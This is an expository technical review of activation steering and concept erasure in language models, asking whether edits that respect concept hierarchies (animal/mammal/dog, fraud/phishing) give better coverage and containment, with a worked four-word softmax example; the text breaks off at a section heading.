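# Whether respecting concept hierarchy makes steering and concept erasure more reliable

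## Concept directions, steering and erasure

Steering and concept erasure control a neural network by editing the numbers it computes between input and output. Steering a language model means pushing those numbers towards or away from a concept, such as politeness or deceit, while the model runs. Erasing a concept means removing it from those numbers so that later stages of the network cannot recover it, or otherwise stopping the model from producing it. Most methods treat each concept in isolation. But some concepts are subtypes of others, so an edit aimed at one concept may miss its subtypes or alter neighbouring concepts. Few experiments have directly tested whether edits that account for these relations control a network better than edits that ignore them.

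The running example is a small tree of concepts with *animal* at the top, *mammal* and *bird* under it, *dog* and *cat* under mammal, and *sparrow* under bird. Mammal is a child of animal and the parent of dog and cat, which are siblings. A second tree represents the hazards that developers want to control. It has *fraud* at the top, with *phishing* (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and *investment fraud* as its children. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, but siblings in the fraud tree can overlap, since an email that harvests passwords by offering a sham investment belongs under both. Trees can also rest on relations other than "is a kind of". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) includes places, where Osaka is part of Japan and Japan is part of Eastern Asia.

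### Hidden states and the directions in them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has a vector called its hidden state, which has several thousand entries in a mid-sized model. The hidden state is the sum of the token's initial embedding and what each layer has added so far.

Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, hidden states for text about dogs lie further along a particular direction than hidden states for other text. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) mentions an exception, the days of the week, which models represent in a circle. When a concept does have a direction, researchers mostly find it in one of two ways.

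The simpler is the difference in means. Collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, record the hidden states at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over texts with the concept) − (mean of h over texts without it)

The recipe needs little data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 texts of each kind. The recipe doesn't specify which texts to use for contrast, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) distinguishes random text from text that expresses the opposite concept. In a hierarchy, the choice of contrast text changes what the vector contains. Subtracting the average for random text from the average for dog text leaves everything typical of dog text, including what dogs share with all mammals and all animals. Subtracting the average for cat text instead largely cancels the shared part.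 Either result could be called "the dog direction", but pushing along the first also pushes towards animals in general. A parent concept's direction similarly depends on the choice of texts. The average over mammal texts is a weighted average over the children that the texts happen to mention, so if nine in ten are about dogs, the mammal direction leans towards dog.

The other method is to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products and predicts from the total whether the concept is present. The weights form a vector w, which serves as the direction. It generally differs from the difference in means because a good classifier gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. In the standard textbook case, the Fisher discriminant, w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance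 of hidden states within each class. Suppose two entries differ by the same amount between dog text and other text, but the first has four times the variance of the second within each class, and the two vary independently. The difference in means weights both equally, while the probe gives the second four times the weight of the first.

A direction that detects a concept well can work poorly for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared difference in means with a probe on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. The two methods detected concepts almost equally well, scoring 0.942 and 0.940 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, difference in means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2.

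Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference in means, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In every model, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. The size of the effect varied by concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, while for sentiment the two were about equal. Neither study concerns hierarchies. But if a hierarchy-aware method uses differences in means and the flat method it is compared with uses probe weights, the hierarchy-aware method may perform better for reasons unrelated to the hierarchy.

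Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few learned vectors, supply directions without labelled examples.

### Steering, ablation and retraining

Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the hidden state at some layer, after which the model carries on as usual:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the strength of the edit, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. Ablation removes whatever component the hidden state has along v, its projection:

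h ← h − (h·v / v·v) v

Steering moves every hidden state by the same amount, whereas ablation moves each one just enough to make its component along the concept direction v zero. Take v = (1, 0) and two hidden states, (3, 4) and (0.5, 4). Steering with α = −1 gives (2, 4) and (−0.5, 4), so the first still has a positive component along v and the second now has a negative one. Ablation gives (0, 4) for both. Ablation can also remove several directions at once by subtracting the projection onto the subspace they span.

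Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified model, and then checked on eleven real ones, that the target concept becomes more probable as the steering strength α grows, generally along an S-shaped curve. The model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of α near zero, so even light steering increases it. At extreme strengths the output no longer depends on the prompt. They also note that steering can shift other concepts whose representations overlap with the target's, which is the concern about sibling concepts. Their proofs cannot settle that concern because they assume that concepts are disjoint sets of words, which excludes a vocabulary where "dog" counts towards dog, mammal and animal at once.

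Both operations leave the model's weights unchanged, as do linear methods of concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023), for example, edits hidden states as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect the concept. In erasure by retraining, developers instead continue training the network on examples chosen to make it lose a concept, which changes many weights without anyone specifying a direction. An edit made while the model runs is easy to switch off, which helps in an experiment but is a drawback when the aim is to keep hazardous knowledge from people who have a copy of the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* blurs this distinction by showing how to build a steering edit permanently into the weights, though someone still chooses the direction beforehand, unlike in retraining.

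### What "more reliable" means

An edit within a hierarchy should have high coverage and high containment. Coverage measures how fully an edit to a parent concept reaches all of its children. Containment measures how well an edit leaves untargeted concepts, such as siblings or the parent, unchanged.

An edit can have good coverage but poor containment, or the reverse. Suppose an engineer wants a model to stop writing about mammals. If the edited model stops writing about dogs but still writes about cats, and describes sparrows as well as before, containment is good but coverage is poor. If it can no longer write about dogs, cats or sparrows, coverage is complete but containment has failed. Similarly, if the edit targets fraud, a model that refuses to write phishing emails but drafts a prospectus for a Ponzi scheme has a gap in coverage. A model that refuses both, and also refuses to help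 a bank warn its customers about scams, lacks containment.

An average score can hide the first kind of failure. If 90 of 100 test prompts concern phishing, an edit that does nothing about investment fraud can still score 90%, so measuring coverage requires a separate score for each child. An edit aimed only at dog, which is at the bottom of the tree, has no children to reach, so the risk is that it damages cat and mammal.

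The closest published measures come from Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, who score an edit for completeness (how fully it changed the target property) and selectivity (how little it changed other properties). They read both from separately trained probes, which estimate what the hidden state encodes before and after the edit. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

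reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, a language model from 2018, using the grammatical number of nouns, and every method traded completeness against selectivity. A method that pushes hidden states across the boundary from singular to plural scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. A removal method built on the same kind of classifiers scored 0.33 and 0.78. They acknowledge that the removal method's low completeness may be partly an artefact, because the probes were never trained on hidden states with no grammatical number. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to a newer model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

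These measures do not carry over to hierarchies unchanged. Canby and colleagues selected the training data for their probes so that the two properties varied independently. This is impossible for dog and mammal, because every dog is a mammal. Selectivity also counts every change outside the target as damage, but removing mammal should affect dog. Measuring coverage and containment requires specifying in advance which related concepts an edit should affect and which it should leave unchanged.

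### Ways to use the hierarchy

A flat intervention uses one direction per concept and ignores how concepts are related. A hierarchy-aware intervention lets parent and child relations determine its directions, targets or rules. The main options are these:

- Edit the parent direction alone, in the hope that the children follow. Sakata and colleagues do something of this kind when they take the hidden state for "Paris", subtract a vector for "part of France", add one for "part of Germany", and check whether the model now places Paris in Germany.
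- Edit only the difference vector, the child's vector minus its parent's. Pushing away from dog minus mammal should remove what is particular to dogs and leave the mammal part in place, most cleanly if the difference vector is at right angles to the parent's.
- Edit the span of all the children, by ablating the whole subspace that the directions for dog, cat and the rest define. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found directions for 55 kinds of harmful content and reports that a single vector captures much of their subspace, in which case ablating the span may gain little over ablating that vector.
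- Spread an edit from parent to children by rule, so that switching off mammal also switches off everything listed under it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds such a dependence into an SAE, where the part that could register "corgi" runs only if "dog" is active.

The last option needs a correct list of which concepts fall under which. Software can build one by finding features that fire only when a candidate parent feature fires, but *Tree SAE* (2026) gives evidence that pairs can pass this test and still have unrelated meanings. An edit that relied on such pairs would also affect concepts unrelated to the target.

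### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison between a hierarchy-aware intervention and a flat one uses the same model, layer and data. It is easy to give the two methods different data by mistake, because a hierarchy-aware method usually needs examples labelled for each child concept. If the flat method sees only a handful of texts about mammals in general, the hierarchy-aware method's extra data may explain any gain. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in AxBench by giving the methods that learn from labels the same small training set for each concept.

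The methods being compared should also make edits of the same size. Wu and colleagues scaled most of their directions to length one, chose the best strength for each method on half of the test instructions, and scored the method at that strength on the other half. For ablation, size also includes the number of dimensions removed. Deleting the span of twenty child concepts can remove twenty dimensions, so a fair comparison is a flat method that also removes twenty, with the removal of a random subspace of the same size as a check.

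An edit can also damage a model's other abilities. Sadeghi and Becker measure this damage on neutral sentences as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the model's next-token predictions without and with the edit. They compare directions only at strengths that produce the same divergence, and use random directions at that divergence as a baseline. When they steered the three models towards admitting ignorance, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for random directions.

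Sadeghi and Becker point out that equal divergence on neutral text does not guarantee equal damage elsewhere. This matters for hierarchies because a sample of encyclopedia sentences will seldom mention cats, so an edit aimed at dogs could ruin the model's handling of cats with little effect on the total divergence. Tests of whether an edit's effects are contained therefore have to include sibling concepts explicitly.

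Winning such a comparison would be little evidence that editing hidden states is the best means of control. In AxBench, prompting the model scored 0.894, compared with 0.239 for the difference in means and 0.165 for SAEs. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a later reply, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

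## How language models represent parent and child concepts

Editing only a child concept's difference vector works most cleanly when that vector is at right angles to the parent's. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the two must be at right angles if a model represents concepts in a certain idealised way, and found that they nearly are in two real models. Researchers disagree about what this shows. Much of the evidence also concerns the vectors a model uses to choose its next word, whereas steering often happens at earlier layers.

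### From directions to vectors with a length

A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final hidden state with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more probable:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

Here λ(x) is the final hidden state for the text x, γ(y) is the unembedding of token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding a vector v to the hidden state changes each token's logit by v·γ(y), whatever the text. Park and colleagues' theory covers only this last step, from the final hidden state to the token probabilities.

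They require that adding a vector for "is an animal" make animal words more probable and change nothing else. It shouldn't affect concepts that can vary independently of animal, such as whether the text is in English or French, or the relative probabilities of different animals. If adding it raised the probability of "dog" relative to "cat", the vector would represent a blend of animal and dog. So every animal word must lie equally far along the animal direction, at some distance b, which makes "cat" exactly as much an animal as "dog" under this definition. Every other word must lie at a single lower point, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero.

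The distance b also gives the concept a natural length. Subtracting one direction from another has no definite result unless both have lengths, so Park and colleagues scale the animal vector to length b. With lengths set this way, bird minus mammal is the direction that switches the output from mammals to birds. A concept with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, is represented by a polytope, a shape with one value's vector at each corner. If the model can give the values any combination of probabilities, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four.

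### The four orthogonality relations

From these definitions Park and colleagues derive four relations, writing ⊥ for "is orthogonal to", that is, at right angles to:

- A parent is orthogonal to its child's difference vector: animal ⊥ (mammal − animal).
- A parent is orthogonal to the contrast between two of its children: animal ⊥ (bird − mammal).
- A contrast between two concepts is orthogonal to a contrast between two children of either one: (animal − plant) ⊥ (bird − mammal).
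- Successive difference vectors down a branch are orthogonal: (mammal − animal) ⊥ (dog − mammal).

The argument for the first relation uses the vector mammal minus animal, which switches the output from non-mammal animals to mammals. Adding the animal vector must not affect the choice among animals, so the animal vector can have no component along mammal minus animal.

A child concept's vector contains its parent's vector, so the two are not orthogonal. If animal = (3, 0, 0), mammal = (3, 3, 0) and bird = (3, −1, 3), then subtracting animal leaves (0, 3, 0) for mammal and (0, −1, 3) for bird, both of which are orthogonal to animal. Bird minus mammal, (0, −4, 3), is also orthogonal to animal. If a whole branch has this form, the dog vector is the sum of three mutually orthogonal vectors: animal, what mammal adds to animal, and what dog adds to mammal. In principle, an edit could then change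 one of these without changing the others.

### The causal inner product

Whether two vectors are orthogonal depends on how one measures angles. The four relations hold under what Park and colleagues call a causal inner product, a version of the dot product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as male or female and English or French, have orthogonal directions. They estimate it by whitening the unembeddings:

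g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Whitening subtracts the average unembedding and rescales the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction. The ordinary dot product between whitened vectors then serves as the causal inner product. A matching change to the hidden states leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Whitening can change angles a great deal. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If the two entries are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and have variances of 4 and 1, whitening halves the first entry. The resulting vectors, (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), have a cosine of −0.6. Park and colleagues found that without whitening, the cosines between parent vectors and difference vectors in Gemma were no longer close to zero.

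Ablation normally uses the ordinary dot product, so projecting the "dog minus mammal" direction out of an unwhitened hidden state can also remove part of the mammal component, even if the two directions are orthogonal under the causal inner product.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Google's Gemma-2B and then on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, with largely similar results. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by the relation "is a kind of", and kept those with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of the Fisher discriminant.

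First they checked that the vectors capture meaning. They fitted each concept's vector on 70% of its words and scored the other 30% on a scale where members should get 1 and other words 0. Held-out members scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings, giving each word another word's vector, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling.

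The orthogonality result needs more care, because two random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Park and colleagues therefore measured the cosine between parent and difference vector under several conditions:

| Unembeddings | Parent | Words used for each concept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | True parent | All | Near 0 |
| Real | Random concept | All | Far from 0 |
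| Shuffled | True parent | All | Near 0 |
| Real | True parent | Separate 70% samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | True parent | Separate 70% samples | About −0.2 |

The random-parent control shows only that a child's vector contains part of its true parent's vector, because a randomly chosen parent would give a cosine far from zero even if it were unrelated to the child. Suppose an unrelated concept has a vector r that is orthogonal to the child's vector and equally long. Subtracting r from the child's vector gives a difference whose cosine with r is −0.71, because the difference contains −r.

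The most important comparison is between real and shuffled unembeddings in the last two rows. When all the words are used, the child's words are a subset of the parent's, and Park and colleagues show that this overlap alone makes averages of random vectors orthogonal. Drawing a separate 70% sample for each concept leaves about 30% of the child's sampled words out of the parent's sample. If the parent has twice as many words as its child, the expected cosine for averages of random vectors is then about −0.24. The cosine for the real unembeddings stayed near zero, presumably because the missing mammal words resemble the ones that remained. The near-zero cosine therefore depends on meaning, though only this comparison shows it.

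### Unrelated concepts show similar geometry

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, challenges the result in an earlier version of the paper, which had won first prize at a 2024 workshop. The critics ran the original code on emotions, such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories of around a hundred random objects each. Both sets produced plots much like those for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed simplices. Replacing the trained unembeddings with random ones gave the same geometry.

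They attribute this to the whitening and the number of dimensions. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are orthogonal and have length one. An invented category "blegg" contains a, b and c, and its subcategory "lant" contains only a. Under Park and colleagues' rule for lengths, the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3. Its dot products with the lant vector and with itself are both 1/3, so it is exactly orthogonal to the difference between the two vectors. (The post uses the sum a + b + c, for which this relation fails, but the argument works with the average.) Any hierarchy invented over these tokens passes the test.

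Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be orthogonal. Most pairs would still be nearly orthogonal by chance, because the cosine between random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma. A handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions will also almost always be the vertices of a polytope, because one almost never falls inside the solid that the others form.

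These arguments show that the plots, the polytopes and a near-zero cosine alone are not evidence that a model encodes a hierarchy. They don't explain two other results. Held-out words scored near 1 with real unembeddings and near 0 with shuffled ones. In the separate samples, the gap between 0 and −0.2 is about nine times the standard deviation for random vectors.

The emotion test is also less damaging than the critics suggest. Joy words scored about zero on the sadness vector, as Park and colleagues' definition requires for every word that lacks the attribute. The critics expected a negative score because joy and sadness are opposites, and they argue that this geometry makes it impossible to steer in both directions. But to move from sadness to joy, one would add the joy vector minus the sadness vector, and the two groups of words lie on opposite sides along that difference.

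### Word co-occurrence reproduces the pattern

If the geometry does reflect meaning, it could still have an ordinary source. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, looked for one in how often words appear near each other. They counted pairs of nouns within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia and compared the counts with what the words' separate frequencies would predict. On average the excess fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps, d, between the two words in WordNet:

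f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

The formula gives 0.57 for a parent and child, one step apart, and 0.17 for siblings, which are two steps apart.

Nava and Wyart then constructed artificial word vectors whose dot products followed this curve, without using a language model, and applied Park and colleagues' procedure to them, including the separate 70% samples. The difference vectors were again nearly orthogonal to their parents, though with more scatter than in Gemma. When they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosines moved far from zero in both the artificial vectors and Gemma. As with the original random-parent control, almost any unrelated vectors would produce that shift. The similarity between the artificial vectors and Gemma's is more informative, because the artificial ones were built from distances alone.

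The symmetry of the tree explains some of these orthogonal relations. *Animal* is one step from both *bird* and *fish*, so its vector has a dot product of 0.57 with each, and therefore zero with *bird* minus *fish*. *Plant* is three steps from both, so *plant* minus *animal* is also orthogonal to *bird* minus *fish*. For single words, these relations hold without assuming that the vectors control the output. The orthogonality between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent vector doesn't follow from tree distances in the same way. It appears once each concept's vector summarises all the words beneath it, and it is only approximate even in the noiseless theory.

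The co-occurrence account also predicts that the main axes of variation among the word vectors should separate broad branches first and finer ones afterwards. In a small tree of organisms, for example, one axis should separate plants from animals, and later ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart tested this on thousands of 15-word subtrees of WordNet, using both Gemma's unembeddings and word vectors computed from co-occurrence. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction better than shuffled vectors did, even when the shuffling only rearranged words within the same subtree.

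They conclude that the geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy. This is well supported, since a much simpler source produces the same pattern. Unlike in the LessWrong critique, the geometry on this account does carry information about meaning, which comes from the statistics of text. Nava and Wyart go further when they write that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their theory covers simple word vectors, not the training of a transformer, and leaves out ambiguous words. It shows that the pattern can be explained without appealing to its usefulness for the model, but it doesn't rule out that usefulness plays a part.

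### Why the origin matters less for control

Adding αv to the final hidden state changes the gap between the logits of two words by α times the dot product of v with the difference between their unembeddings. If the animal vector has equal dot products with the unembeddings of "dog" and "cat", adding it does not change the gap between their logits, whether the equality comes from a dedicated mechanism or from how Wikipedia articles mention animals together. Park and colleagues tested some edits of this kind in Gemma and found that steering along a parent contrast changed the logits of the parent's words far more than the gap between its children's logits.

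The origin of the geometry helps predict where it might fail. If it comes from co-occurrence, it reflects the hierarchy implicit in text, which may not match the hierarchy in a developer's policy. For example, texts about phishing mostly discuss emails and passwords, while texts about investment fraud discuss returns and brokers. The vectors for phishing and investment fraud could therefore share less than those for dog and cat, and an edit to the fraud vector would then affect them unevenly. This remains a conjecture about hazards, because Park and colleagues and Nava and Wyart worked with WordNet.

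The LessWrong critique also implies that finding a difference vector orthogonal to its parent doesn't confirm that the chosen parent and child belong together, because nonsense categories pass the same test. A better check is to score examples that weren't used to compute the vectors.

### Hidden states at earlier layers

Park and colleagues' method for estimating the causal inner product works only at the final layer, and they leave the geometry of earlier layers open. The method also requires single-token words. Sakata and colleagues point out that this excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player.

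Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured hidden states throughout 19 language models and 25 image models. They represented each concept by the average over its members, took parent and child relations from WordNet, and whitened the representations of each model. Three regularities held at every layer:

- Parent and child vectors had an average cosine of about 0.72.
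- Parent and difference vectors had a cosine near zero.
- The difference vectors of siblings had an average cosine of about −0.30, so they pointed partly away from each other.

The vectors for animal, mammal and bird in the earlier example were chosen to resemble this arrangement. Their cosines are about 0.7, exactly 0 and −0.32. If the difference vector is orthogonal to the parent's vector, a cosine of 0.72 between parent and child means that the two orthogonal vectors are about the same length. The difference vector would then account for roughly half of the child's squared length, so editing it alone would be a substantial edit.

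Averaging alone could produce some of this pattern. If a parent's average includes all its children's members and no others, the difference vectors, weighted by number of members, sum to zero. Their weighted dot products with the parent then average out to zero, whatever the vectors are. Four difference vectors of equal length that sum to zero also have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3, close to the measured −0.30. The near-zero cosine is therefore weaker evidence than its appearance at every layer suggests, unless the parents' averages come from separate examples.

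Shang and colleagues' comparison between models is harder to explain that way. They rotated one model's space to line up with another's, fitting the rotation on separate data, and checked whether the vector from one concept to another pointed the same way in both. The average cosine was 0.91 between language models and 0.49 between language and image models. For individual images and captions, there was also considerable agreement between trained networks, but almost none between untrained ones. These vectors connect concepts in general, not only parents and children, but the results indicate that the direction from one concept to another reflects something models learn.

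Nava and Wyart also tested middle layers in Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The ordering from broad to fine branches still exceeded the shuffled baselines, but it was much weaker than in the unembeddings. This result and that of Shang and colleagues can both be right, because Nava and Wyart compared the arrangement of a whole subtree with a prediction, which is a stricter test than one average angle. They also fed the model a single bare word such as "Animal" for each concept, whereas Shang and colleagues averaged over each concept's members, which reduces noise. A difference in means computed from many texts is closer to averaging over members, so steering vectors may show the hierarchy more clearly than the hidden states of single words do.

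### Hierarchies stated in the prompt

All these measurements treat a concept's place in the tree as something the model learned in training. A prompt can also define a hierarchy, such as a company's own classification of incidents. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, tested whether defining a hierarchy in the prompt changes the geometry. They gave models a tree over meaningless tokens, in statements such as "P is the parent of A and B", followed by questions or commands mostly unrelated to the tree. At a layer three-quarters of the way through the model, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt to get one vector per token in the tree.

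They then compared the distances between these vectors with how much the tokens differed in depth in the tree, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was about 0.9 in both Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B for trees of depth two, but only 0.73 in Gemma-31B and 0.63 in Qwen-27B for trees of depth four. The smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, formed no such structure.

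The same happened with words that already had their own geometry. The days of the week form a ring without instructions. When the prompt arranged them in a tree, the ring disappeared and the days separated by depth, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.68 in the two large models.

However, when a prompt states a tree, the model does not represent it with the same geometry as dog and mammal. David and Fomin found that tokens at the same depth clustered together and that parents and children were farthest apart, whereas Shang and colleagues found parents and children close together. Tokens on the lowest level did lie farther apart when their common ancestor was more distant, but siblings were close partly because the prompt mentioned them side by side. David and Fomin do not claim that the model embeds the tree faithfully, and their distance measure does not determine whether difference vectors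 are orthogonal to parents.

For steering, this mainly means that a direction computed from ordinary text may fit poorly when the prompt redefines the categories. The fit may also vary within a single prompt. When David and Fomin imposed a new order on the weekdays, the hidden state at the day's own token still followed the usual order, and hidden states followed the new order only by the end of the sentence. A fixed direction added at every token would act on both orders.

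## What editing each level should do to the output

Suppose a model represents a child concept as its parent's vector plus an orthogonal remainder. The softmax, which turns a hidden state into word probabilities, then determines how an edit at each level changes those probabilities. A model with a four-word vocabulary is small enough to work through by hand, though its numbers are illustrative, not measured from a real model.

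### A model with four words

The hidden state h has three entries, one for each of three orthogonal axes. The first axis is animal, the second separates mammals (positive) from birds (negative), and the third separates dogs (positive) from cats (negative). The word vectors are:

- dog = (1, 1, 1)
- cat = (1, 1, −1)
- sparrow = (1, −1, 0)
- car = (0, 0, 0)

Writing g(word) for a word's vector, the softmax gives:

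P(word) ∝ exp(h·g(word))

Let the hidden state be (1, 1, 1), as it might be after text about dogs. The logits for dog, cat, sparrow and car are then 3, 1, 0 and 0, and their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 24.8, gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04.

The vector for the parent concept animal is (1, 0, 0). Its dot product is the same with all three animals and zero with car. The vector for the parent concept mammal is (1, 1, 0). Its dot product is the same with dog and cat and zero with the other two words. Dog minus mammal is therefore (0, 0, 1), so the difference vector for dog lies along the dog–cat axis.

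All the predictions rest on one property of the softmax. Dividing one word's probability by another's cancels the sum, which leaves

P(y) / P(y′) = exp(h·(g(y) − g(y′)))

Adding αv to the hidden state multiplies this ratio by exp(α v·(g(y) − g(y′))). If two words have the same dot product with v, their ratio stays the same however strong the edit is. The table applies this to edits at each level.

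| Edit | New hidden state | Dog | Cat | Sparrow | Car | All animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Ablate the animal axis | (0, 1, 1) | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Subtract 3 units of the animal axis | (−2, 1, 1) | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Ablate the mammal–bird axis | (1, 0, 1) | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Ablate the whole mammal vector | (0, 0, 1) | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
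| Ablate the dog–cat axis | (1, 1, 0) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Ablate the whole dog vector | (0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Add the whole dog vector | (2, 2, 2) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

### Edits to a parent

Ablating the animal axis lowers each animal's logit by one and leaves car's unchanged, so dog remains 7.4 times as probable as cat. Dog's probability falls only from 0.81 to 0.76 because the other two axes still favour it, so a model edited this way would still write mostly about dogs.

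Subtracting three units of the same axis has a much larger effect than ablating it. The odds of an animal word against car start at 23.8 to 1. Ablation removes the one unit that the hidden state contains, which divides the odds by e, or about 2.7. Subtracting three units divides them by e³, or about 20, and the animals' total probability falls from 0.96 to 0.54. The ratios between the individual animals' probabilities still don't change. An experiment that ablates a parent but steers strongly against a child may therefore show a difference caused by the strength of the edit rather than the level of the concept.

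Ablating a parent's vector also leaves what is specific to each child. Ablating the whole mammal vector leaves dog with a probability of 0.53, and ablating only the mammal–bird axis (mammal minus animal) leaves it at 0.61. To turn "dog" into "some animal", an edit has to remove the dog–cat axis as well, which gives each animal a probability of 0.30 and car 0.11.

This is a reason to ablate the span of the children when the aim is to remove a parent. Ablating the plane that contains the dog and cat vectors gives every word a probability of 0.25, whether the text was about dogs or cats. The same edit changes nothing for text about sparrows, with hidden state (1, −1, 0), so both coverage and containment look perfect. Containment looks perfect partly because the chosen numbers put sparrow's vector at right angles to dog's and cat's. In Gemma, the vectors for mammal and bird share a substantial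 component, and ablating everything under mammal would remove some of that component from text about birds too.

### Removing a child

Ablating the whole dog vector removes dog, but it also stops the model from giving mammals a higher probability than birds, or any animal a higher probability than car. The hidden state (1, 1, 1) lies exactly along that vector, so ablation reduces it to zero and every word has a probability of 0.25.

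This doesn't contradict the theory, because Park and colleagues don't require that an edit leave the edited concept's parent unchanged.

Ablating only the dog–cat axis gives dog and cat a probability of 0.44 each, and sparrow and car 0.06 each. The hidden state still indicates a mammal but no longer indicates which one.

The two edits compare differently on text about cats, where the hidden state is (1, 1, −1) and cat starts at 0.81. Ablating the whole dog vector barely affects cat, which ends at 0.83, and lowers dog from 0.11 to 0.06. Ablating the dog–cat axis protected the parent on text about dogs, but here it damages the sibling, lowering cat to 0.44 and raising dog to the same level.

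The damage is this large because mammal has only two children here. Cat minus mammal is exactly the opposite of dog minus mammal, so removing one removes the other. With more children, the difference vectors need not be opposites. Shang and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.30 between siblings' difference vectors in real models, compared with −1 here, which suggests less damage to each sibling. Still, a test of a difference-vector edit needs text about both the target and its siblings.

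### Adding a child

Adding the whole dog vector raises dog's logit from 3 to 6 and cat's from 1 to 2. Cat's logit gains one unit from the animal axis and one from the mammal–bird axis, and loses one on the dog–cat axis. Cat's probability still falls from 0.11 to 0.02 because dog's logit rises more.

For a small edit, a word's probability rises only if its logit gains more than the average gain across words, weighted by their current probabilities. When dog is already likely, adding the dog vector makes that average high, so cat gains less than average and its probability falls. When animals are unlikely to begin with, cat can rise at first. Starting from (−3, 0, 0), where car has a probability of 0.87, adding one dog vector raises cat from 0.04 to 0.06, and adding a second lowers it to 0.02.

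Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the probability of most words rises to a single peak and then falls as steering gets stronger. They also proved that words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it. Words from a sibling concept can therefore gain probability at moderate strength and lose it at high strength, so an experiment that tests only one strength could miss the effect.

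The gain for cat depends on the vector used for dog. In Park and colleagues' theory, the ideal dog vector has a dot product of zero with every word that does not name a dog, including "cat". The word vector (1, 1, 1) doesn't meet this condition, since its dot product with cat is 1. The direction (1, 1, 2) has a dot product of 4 with dog and 0 with the other three words, so adding 0.75 of it raises dog's logit by the same 3 units and leaves the ratios among cat, sparrow and car unchanged.

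Some spillover to siblings is therefore avoidable, even though they share a parent. Taking the difference in means between text about a concept and random text may well cause this spillover, because the resulting direction includes what the concept shares with its siblings.

### Why containment is incomplete

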